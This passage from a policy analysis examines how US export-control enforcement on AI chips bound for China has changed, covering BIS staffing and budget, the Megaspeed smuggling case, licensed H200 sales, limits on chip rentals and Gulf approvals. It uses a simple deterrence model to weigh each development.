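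The suspension affects AI chips less than other goods, because companies with a Chinese parent already need a licence for those chips wherever they operate. But it still means BIS has to list subsidiaries one by one. The November listing named separate Megaspeed companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If the parent owned at least half of each, the affiliates rule would have covered them and any new subsidiary once BIS had listed the parent.

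The United States postponed a rule it had just introduced for security reasons in exchange for relief from China's own restrictions. This is a much clearer example of bargaining with controls than anything in the Gulf. The relief was valuable because American factories depend on Chinese rare earths, but Beijing learned that a credible threat could delay US controls.

BIS interrupted this pattern when it restricted large rentals to Chinese companies days before Trump left for another meeting with Xi in November 2026. Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest technology control of his second term. The timing suggests that Washington was not treating every control as something to trade, since it could have waited until after the meeting.

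### What BIS is able to check

BIS has to enforce all of this with fewer than 600 funded positions and only about a dozen export control officers abroad. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts the sums in the smuggling cases with the agency's budget.

Congress raised that budget substantially, from about $191 million in fiscal 2025 to about $235 million in fiscal 2026, but the Super Micro case alone concerns goods worth more than ten times the new figure. The staff shortage began long before the Gulf deals, so the deals cannot have caused it.

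In the Megaspeed case, the shortage meant that the government asked Nvidia to carry out the most important site check, even though Nvidia had sold the chips and stood to lose a large customer. Using Nvidia made sense as a first step because it knows its products and can reach data centres quickly. But an independent inspector should then have checked the result, especially after the first count had failed to find 50,000 chips.

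Licensed sales add to BIS's work. BIS expected the January rule to bring in only 100 more applications a year, but each can cover tens of thousands of chips. BIS also promises to use "any methods it deems appropriate" to confirm what exporters certify about their buyers. Checking on 880,000 chips in Chinese data centres would be a large task for an agency that already verifies very few items in China.

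Penalties are a smaller problem. A criminal violation can bring 20 years in prison, and a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. In July 2025 the software company Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Large American companies like these can't easily avoid paying a fine, but a reseller with few assets in the United States may be able to, and the two fugitives in the Megaspeed indictment may never face an American judge.

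### What changed for a would-be smuggler

The earlier condition for deterrence was *p* × *q* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *q* the chance that Washington punishes what it detects, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain. The developments since 2025 have changed these terms in different directions:

| Development | Term | Likely effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| More prosecutions and a larger BIS budget | *p* | Stronger |
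| Reported pause in the Megaspeed investigation | *q* | Weaker |
| Megaspeed's listing and the December indictment | *q* and *F* | Stronger |
| Suspension of the affiliates rule | *F* | Weaker, since a listing reaches fewer companies |
| Licensed H200 sales | *G* | Slightly stronger, since buyers have a legal source |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | *G* | Weaker, since smuggled chips become more valuable |
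| Licence-free chips for approved entities in the UAE | *p* | Weaker in the UAE |

The Megaspeed delay matters because deterrence can depend on small changes in *q*. The trader in the earlier example stood to gain $4 million and lose $50 million. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the trader obeys only if Washington punishes at least 80 per cent of the violations it detects. A few well-publicised cases in which officials hesitate could lower *q* below that level, and a few prompt indictments could raise it again.

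Licensing and rentals also affect *G*. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler's premium for one, so the January decision may have helped enforcement a little even though it weakened the expectation of denial. The effect must be small while so few H200s arrive, and it does not extend to newer chips, which are still under a presumption of denial.

Restricting rentals does the opposite. Suppose Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips bid up the price of smuggled ones, raising the trader's gain from $4 million to $6 million. Even if Washington punishes every violation it finds, the chance of detection needed to deter the trader rises from 8 to 12 per cent. The November rule closes an important gap, but it will push some demand towards smuggling unless BIS also gets better at finding missing chips.

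### How much comes from the Gulf?

Very little of the weakening can be traced to the Gulf approvals. Smuggling was well established before May 2025, and most of the chips in Epoch's estimate had probably reached China before Humain or G42 received any. BIS had left foreign rentals without a specific control since 2023, and the staff shortage began even earlier.

The sales to China are harder to separate from the Gulf deals, because the administration defended both with similar arguments. Supporters of the Gulf deals said that buyers in Abu Dhabi would come to depend on American technology, and Rhodium Group describes the same hope among those who want to sell more to China. Trump announced the H200 decision less than three weeks after BIS licensed chips for G42 and Humain, but the timing doesn't show that one approval led to the other. The administration had already accepted chip sales to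 China with the H20 arrangement in August 2025, before any of that autumn's Gulf licences. Its general willingness to trade chips for money and influence is a more likely cause of both decisions.

Rhodium Group forecasts that the United States would have 12 times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of 6 times, if Washington stopped smuggling, enforced its limits on remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. This suggests that these three measures matter most. None of them requires Washington to cancel the Gulf approvals, though enforcing the limits on remote access would include checking who rents chips in Abu Dhabi.

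The July 2026 rule weakened enforcement in one way. It ended individual licences for G42 and the other approved entities, which lowered the chance of discovering a problem in the UAE. The effect is small while G42 has few chips, but it will grow as the Abu Dhabi campus fills with them.
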